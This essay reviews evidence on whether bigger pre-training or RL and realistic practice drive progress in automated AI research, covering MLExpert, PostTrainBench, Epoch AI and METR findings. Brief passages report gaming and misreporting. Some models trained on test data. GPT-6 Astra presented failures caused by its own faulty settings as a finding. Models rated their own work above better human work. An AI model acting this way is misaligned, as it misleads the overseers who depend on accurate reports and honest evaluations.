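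Research tasks also take far more compute per attempt than chess puzzles. Each RL step in the chess experiments used 256 puzzles with eight attempts at each, or 2,048 attempts, and 2,000 steps took about 160 processor-hours for a 50-million-parameter model. If each attempt were a ten-hour run on PostTrainBench, a single step would take 20,480 processor-hours. RL on full-length research tasks therefore has to learn from far fewer attempts, which should make the base model's initial success rate even more important.

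More detailed rewards could reduce this dependence. Zhang and colleagues gained 4 to 5 points on their hardest word problems by also rewarding correct intermediate steps. Research-engineering tasks often have graded scores, so an agent can get a higher reward for even a slight improvement to a small model. But the agent still has to produce a working model, which most of Kimi K2 Thinking's runs on PostTrainBench probably didn't. If all eight runs in a group fail to produce one, they get the same score and RL can't learn from them.

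## How far small models catch up when trained on research tasks

A 35-billion-parameter model trained on machine-learning competitions now wins medals in them about as often as Kimi K3, which has 80 times as many parameters. This is the best evidence that research engineering doesn't always need a very large model. It is weaker evidence that large-scale pre-training is unnecessary, because about 70% of the small model's improvement came from imitating other models' runs, and the model it imitated in the competitions had about 750 billion parameters. Larger models also seem to keep a lead on scientific tasks, which are less like the competitions.

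### A specialist for each competition

In 2025, a 3-billion-parameter model beat much larger models in some Kaggle competitions after enough training on each one. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B with RL on 12 competitions from MLE-bench, one at a time. The model wrote programs in batches of 128, the researchers' system ran them, and each program's score became its reward. Training took one to three days per competition on eight A100 GPUs. The larger models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, ran in the AIDE harness for at least 24 hours without further training.

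Yang and colleagues count eight competitions in which the small model had the best score, but their table shows seven. On average, the small model scored 22% better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The researchers first had to stop RL from favouring programs that run quickly. If the model writes program x with probability π(x), and x takes t(x) seconds to run, the number of times it finishes in a training period of length T is roughly

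n(x) ≈ π(x) × T / t(x)

A ten-second program therefore produces 60 times as many parameter updates as an equally likely ten-minute one. In an early experiment, the model soon wrote only simple programs that ran in under a second. The researchers fixed this by multiplying each update by the program's running time, which cancels t(x). They also gave partial credit by scoring a complete failure −10 and adding 0.1 for each stage a program completed, such as loading the data.

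These results provide little evidence about general skill. The researchers chose competitions in which the model could already produce at least one valid solution in 128 attempts before training. They trained it separately for each competition, using the official grader's score on the test data as the reward, and then reported the best of the final 128 programs. The larger models had no such feedback. The researchers left training a single agent for many competitions to later work.

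### Practice on miniature tasks

A general agent needs practice on many competitions, and running the programs takes a long time. Zhou and colleagues made this practice faster by inventing small competitions. A group of AI agents adapts a real competition to a new subject while keeping its structure. The agents then make up a rule that links the data to the right answers, add noise, and generate only 50 to 200 examples. For example, a competition about animal photographs can become one about road damage, in which the severity depends on the proportion of edge pixels in the image.

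This process produced 848 training tasks from 60 real competitions. The average program took 14 seconds to run instead of 196, so the researchers could apply GRPO to complete runs of up to 20 turns. Up to 40% of the reward was for using the required format and submitting a valid file, and the rest was for beating the median and medal thresholds.

In the harness used for training, RL raised the number of medals won on MLE-bench Lite, the 22 easiest competitions in MLE-bench, from three to five for Qwen3-8B, from four to five for Qwen3-14B, and from three to six for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won seven. The gains depended on the harness. In AIDE, Qwen3-30B-A3B won three medals both before and after RL. On the 62 competitions of MLE-Dojo, its score rose from 29.1 to 38.6 in MLE-Agent but only from 26.0 to 28.7 in AIDE.

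### How MLExpert learned

In *MLExpert*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained the released version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on full-size competitions. Their harness saves every version of the agent's program with its results, and the model decides which version to develop further, when to run an experiment and what to submit.

The first SFT stage used agent runs from the Chinese company StepFun to teach general coding and tool use. The second used 636 runs by larger models. GLM-5.2 produced 412 runs on 236 competition tasks and 143 runs on scientific tasks, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max produced another 81 runs on scientific tasks. The researchers removed tasks that overlapped with their tests.

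A long run can contain good work followed by hours of decline, so Du and colleagues selected the competition runs by their results. They discarded any run that never beat at least 40% of the human competitors. For the others, they measured how far the later submissions fell below the best one:

d = (best − average of later submissions) / best

If the best submission beat 80% of competitors and the later ones beat 70% on average, d is 12.5%. When d was above 5%, the researchers cut the run off shortly after its best submission. They then trained the model to predict what the teacher wrote, but not the computer's replies.

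RL followed. Ordinary RL would wait up to 12 hours for a run to finish and then give every decision in it the same credit. Du and colleagues divided each run into windows:

1. A window begins after one experiment's result and ends with the next result. It includes all the analysis and code that the model wrote in between.
2. The result determines the reward for the whole window.
3. Training makes everything the model wrote in the window more likely if the reward is positive and less likely if it is negative.
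4. The training program can use a finished window immediately, while the run continues.

| Result of the experiment | Reward |
|---|---|
| Error caused by the model | −1.0 |
| No such error, but no submission that can be scored | −0.6 |
| Valid submission without a medal | −0.4 |
| Bronze or silver medal | 1.0 |
| Gold medal | 2.0 |

A valid submission also gains 0.2 if it improves on the previous valid one and loses 0.2 if it is worse. Because these rewards are fixed, even a series of failures changes the model, whereas GRPO doesn't update the model when every attempt gets the same reward. But the reward is always negative without a medal, so RL can reinforce good decisions only if the model already wins medals fairly often.

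The model also changes during a long run, so an older version may have written part of a window. To correct for this, the training program calculates

q = p(current) / p(older)

for each token, where the two probabilities come from the current version and the one that wrote the token. It multiplies the token's effect on training by q, and ignores the token if q is below 0.2 or above 4. If the older version gave a token a probability of 10% and the current one gives it 15%, the token counts 1.5 times.

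Using windows also cut the share of time the training hardware was idle for lack of data, from 88% under GRPO to 39%.

### Level with Kimi K3 in competitions

Each stage of training improved the medal rate on MLE-bench Lite. The figures are averages over three runs, or 66 attempts:

| Training so far | Medal rate | Medals in 66 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Released Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 37.9% | 25 |
| General SFT | 47.0% | 31 |
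| SFT on competitions and science | 62.1% | 41 |
| RL | 72.7% | 48 |

SFT supplied 16 of the 23 extra medals and RL supplied the other seven. The RL method mattered a lot. The same SFT model scored 62.1% without RL, 56.1% after GRPO and 60.6% after another standard method. The standard errors are four to five points, so these two methods may have made no real difference, but they clearly didn't produce the ten-point gain.

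In a competition to recognise bird calls, the models before and after RL started with similarly poor solutions, scoring 0.60 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The SFT model, which had not been through RL, raised its score to 0.88. The RL model reached 0.964 by moving from simple audio features to a pre-trained audio network and then to a fine-tuned transformer. This is a single example, but it fits the idea that RL taught the model to keep improving its work.

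In the same harness, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.5 also scored 72.7%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 77.3%. Each of these larger models was run only once, so GPT-5.6 Sol's lead is a single medal. The medal rate doesn't capture all of the remaining gap, because Kimi K3 won gold in 64% of competitions, compared with 50% for MLExpert, and beat the median human in 95%, compared with 85%.

The test may also be too easy to separate the best models. Its competitions are old (the bird competition is from 2013), and winning solutions may have been in all the models' pre-training data.

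Du and colleagues repeated the test in Claude Code, a harness they hadn't designed for the model. MLExpert scored 69.7% and the original Qwen model scored 42.4%, so most of the improvement remained after the change of harness. GLM-5.3 scored 77.3%, 7.6 points higher than MLExpert.

### The same approach with a search procedure

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontis-MA1*, trained the same Qwen model differently. A fixed search procedure controls the work, and the model drafts programs, improves them, debugs them, and combines two earlier programs. The supervised fine-tuning data had 26,259 examples, nearly all of which GLM-4.7 generated. For new drafts, the researchers kept at most the four best-scoring programs per task in each round of collection. For revisions, they kept steps that contributed to a medal-level program.

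The search keeps only the best program it finds, so the RL stage puts extra weight on the best attempt in each group. Apart from a technical adjustment, the advantage of attempt i is

A = exp(βr) / m − 1

where r is its reward, m is the average of exp(βr) over the other attempts, and β controls how strongly the best attempts stand out. Suppose three attempts get a reward of 0.5 and one gets 0.9. Under GRPO, the best attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58, so its effect is three times as large as each of theirs. With β set to 5 for illustration, the advantages are 6.39 and −0.68, a ratio of about nine.

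In the same search procedure, the trained model won medals in 60.6% of attempts, compared with 39.4% for the original. It also beat its teacher, GLM-4.7, which scored 51.5%, and came close to GLM-5.2, which scored 62.1%. Adding general advice drawn from other competitions to the procedure raised the trained model's medal rate to 71.2%. This was on a processor limited to 12 gigabytes of memory, far less than the H200 that MLExpert used.

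The team also applied its approach to the older Qwen3-30B-A3B, which rose from 34.9% to 53.0%. The newer model started 4.5 points ahead and finished 7.6 points ahead. The chess experiments would predict this widening gap if the newer model had better pre-training. But the difference in improvement is two medals in 66 attempts, and the two models also differ in their original post-training.

### More post-training on one base model

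Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 show the effect of post-training more clearly because they share a base model, though both are large, with about 750 billion parameters each. Caixin's *Z.AI Pushes AI Model With Coding Edge to Rival Anthropic, Open AI* (2026) describes the Chinese company's August release of GLM-5.3 as a bet that intensive post-training could improve coding without a larger base model. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training.

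| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostTrainBench | 31.7 | 39.8 | 32.0 | 41.8 |
| DeepSWE | 46.2 | 66.9 | 67.5 | 69.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 81.0 | 88.2 | 88.3 | 88.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 54.7 | 62.5 | 59.8 | 63.9 |

On PostTrainBench, post-training alone closed about 80% of the gap between GLM-5.2 and Claude Fable 5. GLM-5.2's initial score evidently fell well short of what its pre-training made possible. The same could be true of any finished model on a leaderboard.

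The size of this gain is uncertain. Z.ai did its own testing of GLM-5.3, over three runs, and replaced one of the benchmark's checks for cheating because it had produced false alarms. Results on function calling alone can also shift a PostTrainBench total by several points, and the model card gives only the total, so readers can't tell how much of the gain came from function calling.

Z.ai seems to have achieved most of this with more practice tasks. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), the company kept GLM-5.2's training recipe but used more environments, of more different kinds. An environment here is a simulated workspace in which a model practises. Constellation Research quotes Z.ai as saying it made these tasks "less like coding exercises and more like real units of expert work".

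GLM-5.3 is consistent with Lambert's suggestion that distillation may matter less as RL plays a larger role, but doesn't confirm it. *GLM-5.3* (2026), from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, describes Z.ai as strong in post-training and Kimi as "more of a pretraining masterpiece", though it calls this an oversimplification. Z.ai hasn't disclosed the training data specific to GLM-5.3, so outsiders can't tell whether stronger models' outputs contributed to the gain.

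### What distillation does to the argument

Distillation trains the student to assign a higher probability to each token that the teacher wrote. This can teach it steps that it would almost never take by itself, whereas RL can only reinforce steps that the student already takes. *Frontis-MA1* used SFT before RL for this reason.

An early study gave reason to doubt that distillation could teach real ability. In 2023 Gudibande and colleagues trained open models to imitate ChatGPT's answers. The models picked up ChatGPT's style and sounded convincing, but they hardly improved on tasks that the examples didn't cover. The researchers concluded that building better base models would help more than further imitation.

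Zhou and colleagues got a similar result when they trained the Qwen3 models to imitate Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs on the 60 original competitions. The 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter models won no more medals on MLE-bench Lite than before, and the 30-billion-parameter model won two more. Imitation also caused the drop in valid submissions in MLE-Agent mentioned earlier, whereas RL on the miniature competitions raised the same model's rate from 71% to 84%. The models apparently learned something more general from RL than from imitation, which taught them habits suited to one harness.

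MLExpert shows that imitation can work much better than this. Its SFT used far more runs, selected by their results, and began with general agent training. The paper doesn't test these differences separately. It also doesn't report the SFT model's score in Claude Code, so the final model's success there may be partly due to RL.

A student can also overtake its teacher, as Frontis-MA1 did with GLM-4.7, because it learns from selected successes and then improves through RL. MLExpert may have overtaken GLM-5.2 too. It scored 69.7% in Claude Code, and *Frontis-MA1* reports 59.1% for GLM-5.2, but apparently with a much weaker processor.

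But the student still depended on the teacher for a good start. The second SFT stage used about 302 million tokens eight times over. With 3 billion active parameters, the usual formula gives

6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (8 × 302 × 10⁶) ≈ 4 × 10¹⁹ operations

which is less than a sixty-thousandth of Kimi K2's pre-training. (The true figure is higher, because the formula leaves out the extra cost of very long passages.) A stage this cheap raised the medal rate by 15 points because somebody had already paid to train GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Max.

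The experiment doesn't show whether RL could have taken the original Qwen model to 72.7% without the larger models' runs, which matters a great deal for explaining what produces the skill. Zhou and colleagues did use RL without imitation, but their best result was seven medals in 22 competitions, by Qwen3-14B in AIDE. They started from an older Qwen model and used much smaller tasks, so better RL might get further. A company deciding which model to run may not care where the skill came from, because a 35-billion-parameter agent that does the job is cheaper to run than a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

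MLExpert also did not start from weak pre-training. Its starting model belongs to the same series as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which was far better than Nemotron-3-Nano at fixing bugs after identical SFT. MLExpert's success is therefore good evidence that a model can do well with few parameters, but much weaker evidence that it can do well with poor pre-training data. To test the effect of pre-training data, researchers would have to apply the MLExpert recipe to several base models of the same size.

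### What carries over to other work

Du and colleagues also tested MLExpert on tasks that were less like its training:

| Test | Original Qwen | MLExpert | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NatureBench Lite, matched the published result | 40% | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| NatureBench Lite, clearly beat it | 0% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Program for solving AIME problems | 23.3% | 43.7% | 48.1% | 40.0% |

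NatureBench asks an agent to equal or improve on results from papers in Nature-family journals, without access to the papers' methods. It measures the relative gap

g = (agent's result − published result) / |published result|

with the sign reversed if lower results are better. An agent matches the paper if g is at least 0 and clearly beats it if g is above 0.1. If the published accuracy is 0.80, for example, the agent needs more than 0.88 to clearly beat it.

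MLExpert improved a lot on NatureBench Lite, but this is only partly a test of transfer, because over a third of the runs in its second SFT stage came from tasks that the researchers had built in much the same way from other Nature-family papers. Kimi K3 stayed ahead on both measures. GLM-5.2, MLExpert's main teacher, did better still in the results that *Frontis-MA1* lists, matching all ten papers and clearly beating seven. MLExpert may have caught up with its teacher in competitions but not in science.

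These differences are unreliable because there were only ten tasks and MLExpert had only one run. GLM-5.2 appears to do better than its successor, GLM-5.3, which matched nine papers and clearly beat five. If luck or different hardware explains that two-task difference, it could also explain Kimi K3's two-task lead over MLExpert. Another 35-billion-parameter model, Nex-N2.5-mini, matched eight papers, one more than MLExpert, but clearly beat only two.

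The AIME test is further from the training data and closer to AI research. The agent has four hours to write a program that solves competition mathematics problems by calling the small model GPT-4.1-nano up to ten times per problem. It can change the prompts, add checks or combine several answers. It develops the program on the 2025 problems, and the researchers then test the finished program on those from 2023, 2024 and 2026.

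The program that asks GPT-4.1-nano once solves 20.0% of the test problems, and a majority vote over five answers solves 24.8%. The original Qwen model's program did no better than the vote. MLExpert's program solved 38.1% after SFT and 43.7% after RL, slightly more than Kimi K3's. Each model produced only one final program, so the ranking of MLExpert, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 could easily change, but MLExpert's 20-point improvement over the original Qwen model is much less likely to be luck.

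The last test covered 12 research problems in which the agent redesigns one component of an algorithm. The average score rose from 0.322 to 0.425, with improvements on ten problems. Four problems accounted for 87% of the gain, and the largest gain was on a problem about finding causes in data. The score for compressing a trained model's weights, one of the problems closest to ordinary AI engineering, rose only from 0.444 to 0.457. The test did not include larger models.

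All these tasks give the agent a score to improve and let it test its ideas within hours. MLExpert seems to have learned a general routine of trying something, measuring it, keeping what helps and repeating. That routine would be useful on PostTrainBench or in editing weights, where stronger models also do better mainly through repeated testing. There is no comparable evidence for research in which the agent has to choose the question or judge an idea before anyone can measure it. *Frontis-MA1* acknowledges that its system is better at improving solutions than at judging which ideas are worth pursuing, and that its agents practise on separate machine-learning problems and take little part in improving language models themselves.

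Neither team reports a PostTrainBench score, which would show whether practice in competitions helps a small agent train a language model. Running all 28 tasks once, at up to ten hours each, would take at most 280 processor-hours. A score near Kimi K3's 32.0 for MLExpert would greatly weaken the case that research engineering needs a very large model. A score near the untrained models' 7.5 would suggest that MLExpert's skill is mostly limited to the kinds of task it practised.

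## Whether further foundation-model training will improve automated research

Better foundation models will probably keep speeding up the parts of AI research that have a clear goal and a quick way to check the result. This already seems to be happening at Anthropic, whose models have been improving about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because of help from AI. But no public evidence separates the contribution of pre-training from that of RL. Current agents are still poor at deciding when to drop a failing approach and at recognising which of their results matter.

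### From a gap to a forecast

A simple argument for optimism is that large pre-training runs made frontier models better than small ones at research engineering, so even larger runs should produce better automated researchers. Even if pre-training did create most of the gap, the forecast needs some further assumptions:

- Past returns continue. Comparing small models with frontier models shows what extra pre-training achieved up to today's scale, whereas the forecast is about larger scales. Each tenfold increase in compute removes a smaller amount of prediction error than the one before.
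- The measured tasks resemble research. Most of the benchmarks give the agent a target and a score. Researchers also have to choose the question and judge whether an answer is interesting.
- Nothing else becomes the limit first. An agent with excellent ideas still needs processors to test them.

The second assumption is getting harder to check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude from METR's tests of public models that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

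The forecast is also more likely to hold for foundation-model training as a whole than for pre-training alone. Developers usually improve the data, RL and harness when they release a new model, so the new agent may well be a better researcher even if pre-training contributed little. The distinction matters mainly to someone deciding which stage to spend more on.

### Carrying out a plan and changing it

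Lim and colleagues, who found that agents on PostTrainBench almost never change their plan, also propose a way to divide an agent's shortfall into two parts. A strategy s is a choice of training method, data source and sequence of stages. The execution x is everything else, such as the learning rate, the data format and the bug fixes. Let V*(s) be the best score that strategy s can reach with perfect execution, and V* the best score that any strategy can reach. If an agent sticks with its initial strategy s₁ and gets a best score of V, then

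V* − V = [V* − V*(s₁)] + [V*(s₁) − V]

The first bracket is the number of points lost by choosing the wrong strategy, and the second is the number lost through imperfect execution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent reaches 65 with SFT, perfect SFT would reach 80, and SFT followed by RL could reach 90. The agent loses 10 points to its strategy and 15 to its execution, and tuning SFT better cannot recover the 10 points lost to strategy.

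Agents seem to pick their starting strategy, s₁, out of habit. Agents in Claude Code started with SFT of all the small model's weights in 72% of cases, while agents in Codex started with a method that trains only a small set of weights in 90% of cases. This difference held for every combination of benchmark and small model. Even on AIME 2025, where final scores stayed close to zero, no agent switched strategies from one training run to the next more than 10.6% of the time.

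To help Claude Opus 4.6 train a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, the researchers then gave it a journal of its experiments, a library of training advice, and a second agent that diagnosed each version of the trained model. The average score on three benchmarks rose from 33.3 to 48.6. Opus followed all 22 of the second agent's suggestions about execution but none of its 21 suggestions about strategy. In one run, the journal recorded that supervised fine-tuning had stopped helping, and Opus wrote a script for reinforcement learning but never launched it.

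The researchers returned to a point partway through a finished run and told the agent to switch to a particular alternative strategy. With the same remaining budget, the redirected run beat the original on all three benchmarks, by up to 17.44 points. When they only asked the agent to reconsider its strategy, it reaffirmed the old one every time. The agent could evidently carry out the alternative but didn't choose it on its own.

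In Lim and colleagues' own results, the journal, library and second agent closed about half of the remaining gap between Opus's result and Qwen's official finished version, with no change of strategy. On HumanEval the score rose from 32.0 to 62.8, almost as high as the official version's 66.5. These gains contradict their conclusion that execution has limited room for improvement. They also conclude that the main constraint is the decision to change strategy, and strategy probably does matter more on AIME. The score there reached only about 5.6, compared with 33.3 for the official version, and roughly 14 million extra tokens produced one more correct answer.

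The evidence about switching is also limited to one redirected run per benchmark, and the researchers chose when to switch and what to switch to. It shows that a better approach existed, but not that agents would generally do better by switching more often.

The study doesn't show whether a better base model would fix the problem, because every one of these interventions used Opus 4.6. The researchers left out newer Claude models because, in preliminary runs, they either gave highly variable results or trained on test data. Missing knowledge doesn't seem to be the cause, since Opus had enough knowledge of RL to write the script. More pre-training is therefore not an obvious fix. The harness can help, as GLM-5.2 switched much more often in TrainExplorer.

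### Research tasks at Epoch AI

Epoch AI has tested models on its own work, which includes planning research projects, running pilot experiments and designing graphics. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 such tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*) and required the outputs to meet the standard it expects of employees. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

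The models may have met the easier requirements, so a score of 65% doesn't mean they are 65% of the way to doing the job. They could generate promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An agent that makes this mistake in a long project could spend days investigating an effect caused by its own settings.

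*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Again, none of the six met the employee standard, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people. This bias could limit the value of repeated attempts, which help only if the best one can be identified.

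GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% in November, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's general capability index. A model's general score therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it does this kind of work. Because both models are proprietary, outsiders can't tell which stage of training produced the gap.

The results are discouraging for full automation but don't show that progress has stopped. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing solved tasks keeps the test difficult, but the average score can then stay flat even as models improve. The tasks are also closer to a research analyst's job than to training language models. An October article from Epoch AI concluded that AI cannot yet automate AI research but will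 claim that it can.

### What Anthropic's own research shows

A better agent doesn't necessarily make a company's research faster, because people may have to check its work or wait for experiments. The best evidence on whether it does comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, examining internal test scores, training compute, staffing and surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees.

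METR concluded that Anthropic's models have been improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure is the growth of Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI capability index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

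Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding Anthropic's unreleased internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems.) Results from the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. A single jump could come from one unusually good training run, while a lasting increase in speed fits better with AI helping the researchers.

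METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also says it is plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

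Pre-training may still be important. Compute could drive the ordinary part of Anthropic's progress, and researchers with AI assistance may be finding better ways to pre-train, which would improve the models without extra compute. METR saw internal data on pre-training, RL and the compute used for each, so it may have a good idea of how much each stage contributed to the gains. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders can't use the report to attribute the gains to either stage.

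Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI would have to help researchers to produce a doubling. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted material. The calculation treats capability as the product of training compute and a "compute multiplier", which rises as researchers find more efficient methods. If better methods supplied a share s of past growth, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, then doubling the overall rate requires methods to improve

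(1 + s) / s

times as fast. This gives 3 if s is a half and 2.5 if it is two-thirds, which matches Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3.

Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the rate of discovery is proportional to

√(labour × experiment compute)

so with the same experiment compute, tripling the rate takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and its cause, Cotra estimates that the labour increase had to be about four- to ninefold when the acceleration began. It would need to be larger now, perhaps tenfold, because the easiest discoveries go first. Anthropic staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

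The agreement between these figures offers limited reassurance, because the square root gives labour and compute equal weight and the answer is very sensitive to that choice. To find methods 2.5 times as fast, the company would need 3.7 times the labour if labour's weight were 0.7, but 21 times if it were 0.3. People are also bad at judging how much faster a tool makes them.

In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings. A task that Claude leads may be easy or hard, and people might have done it equally fast, so the figure measures delegation, not speed or quality. Anthropic also released new models, improved its tools and presumably learned to trust Claude with more during those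 six months, so the rise can't be attributed to pre-training in particular.

The figure is also a shaky basis for prediction, because the result depends at least as much on the assumed shape of the curve as on the data. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data to Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. A straight line through just the February and August figures reaches 50% in about February 2027. An S-shaped curve through the same two figures, which assumes steady growth in the log-odds, would have reached 50% in October 2026.

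### Agents inside a pre-training run

If better agents could also improve pre-training, each new base model might help to produce the next. The 801 team tried this while training its 30-billion-parameter model and describes the results in *No Second Run*. Improvement normally comes from repeatedly proposing a change, running it, measuring the result and keeping the change if it helps. PostTrainBench suits this process because each trial takes at most ten processor-hours and ends with a score.

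A full pre-training run is poorly suited to automated research. The team estimates that one takes hundreds of thousands of processor-hours over several months, and even 100,000 processor-hours would be enough for 10,000 full-length trials on PostTrainBench. Most projects have the resources for only one such run. No single score measures the run's real aim, which is post-training headroom. The team therefore gave the agents smaller, repeatable tasks, such as finding bugs, improving filters for web pages and checking how much of a website a crawler had collected.

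In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer works badly if the router sends most tokens to the same few experts. In one investigation during the second pilot run, agents noticed severe imbalances in layers 15 and 18, even though the average over all layers looked normal. They searched more than 130 versions of the training code and 106 types of setting, and traced the problem to a change in the penalty for uneven expert use and its interaction with the optimizer. The team then changed how it calculated the penalty and made several other changes.

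Agents also worked backwards from the model's strange outputs. Given only a marker for a new example, the pilot model wrote an endless series of almost identical division problems. The agents wrote programs to search all 1,053 parts of the training data for similar text, then traced the suspicious parts back through the processing steps. The cause was a set of instructions for generating synthetic data that produced too little variety. People decided which problems to investigate first and approved each fix.

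The team used agents to solve five problems of this kind in about a month and says such problems can take months without them. It had no comparable project without agents, so how much time they saved is uncertain. Much of the benefit came from a shared record of settings, results and failed ideas, which let the agents connect evidence from teams that normally work separately.

The main run is harder to learn from because nobody can repeat it. After 3 trillion tokens, the imbalance in layer 15 was about a third as large as in the second pilot. It then rose sharply while the model's benchmark scores improved more and more slowly. The imbalance might have caused the slowdown, or both might be normal at that point in training. To find out, the team would have had to repeat trillions of tokens of training with only that setting changed.

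Smaller experiments can answer some of these questions, and large developers can afford many more of them. But the 801 team argues that small differences between settings can become large at trillion-token scale. When a question involves data, architecture and infrastructure together, a reliable test can cost as much as the run it is meant to protect. Agents can therefore speed up pre-training research a lot by diagnosing faults, even if they can't use the rapid trial and error that makes them good at PostTrainBench.

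### The case for more pre-training

One argument that larger pre-training runs will keep improving automated research is that the gains from RL depend on the pre-trained model. In the chess experiments, better pre-trained models gained more from the same RL. The effect could be stronger for research tasks, where each attempt takes hours, so a base model that succeeds slightly more often could greatly reduce the RL compute needed.

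The newest large models are also encouraging. The newsletter Latent Space calls GPT-6 Astra the first "Stargate" model, after OpenAI's giant data-centre project, and reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considers it the automated research intern he had been hoping for. It launched in the year that OpenAI's pre-training loss began to fall much faster. However, OpenAI credits RL and alignment work as well as pre-training, so the model's success doesn't show which mattered most.

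The case for larger pre-training runs would be much weaker if a developer trained a new base model with a much lower loss, gave it the same post-training as its predecessor, and found no improvement on unfamiliar research tasks. Developers could run this comparison now, and may already have done so privately.

### The case for RL and realistic practice

Alternatively, base models may already contain most of the necessary knowledge and now need practice using it. Z.ai raised GLM's PostTrainBench score by about eight points without changing the base model, and MLExpert matched Kimi K3's medal rate with a small fraction of its parameters. In the chess experiments, the best share of compute for RL also rose with the total compute budget.

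Practice could even reduce agents' reluctance to change strategy. Lim and colleagues suggest copying a run at a decision point, letting one copy continue and telling the other to switch, and using the difference in their results as a reward. Over many examples, the agent would learn when a change is worthwhile. This would take a lot of compute because every example needs two long runs, and nobody has yet shown that it works.

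Realistic tasks also reveal how quickly agents learn from feedback. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed team, has 134 tasks, 39 of them in science and machine learning. Agents work for at least 12 hours, test their ideas locally, and submit results to a hidden judge. Averaged over many tasks, an agent's best score so far follows the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

where t is the time spent, S_max is the highest score the agent would eventually reach, t_mid is the time it takes to get halfway there, and β controls how steep the curve is. With invented values of 60 for S_max, four hours for t_mid and 1 for β, the agent scores 45 after 12 hours. An agent that learns twice as fast, with a t_mid of two hours, scores about 51. Neither can ever exceed 60.

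ByteDance's team finds that the learning speed of frontier agents has doubled about every three months since September 2025. It also finds that agents do better with one long run than with several independent restarts, so they use what they have learned. The models' weights don't change during these runs, so the test measures how well a finished model uses feedback. Newer models may do this better because of RL, pre-training or a longer memory.

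The curve's near-perfect fit (R² = 0.998) is also less impressive than it sounds, because averaging best-so-far scores over 134 tasks smooths out nearly all the irregularities, and other S-shaped curves fit almost as well. The researchers could use the smooth average to predict the rest of a 12-hour run from the first 6.5 hours to within a point, but it doesn't help predict how the next generation of models will perform.

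The main doubt about RL is whether the skills it teaches transfer to unfamiliar tasks. If a developer kept adding research environments to one base model's training and its agents improved only on tasks like those they had practised, that would count strongly against the idea that realistic practice is enough, especially if a new base model did better on unfamiliar tasks after the same training.

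### The case that judgement and experiments will be the limit

A more sceptical view is that models will get better at carrying out research without automating it, because they lack judgement or because experiments take too much compute. Epoch AI's work supports the claim about judgement. If an agent mistakes its own faulty setup for a discovery, becoming a better programmer would only help it produce false findings faster. The PostTrainBench agents likewise kept refining approaches that had stopped working, however many tokens they used.

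These failures may not last, however. An agent can already switch strategy when a person tells it to, and giving a few instructions takes far less time than a day of work. A company could therefore get most of the benefit of automated research long before agents have good judgement. Some judgements are also easy to turn into measurements, as the 801 team's agents did for parts of data collection that engineers had adjusted by feel.

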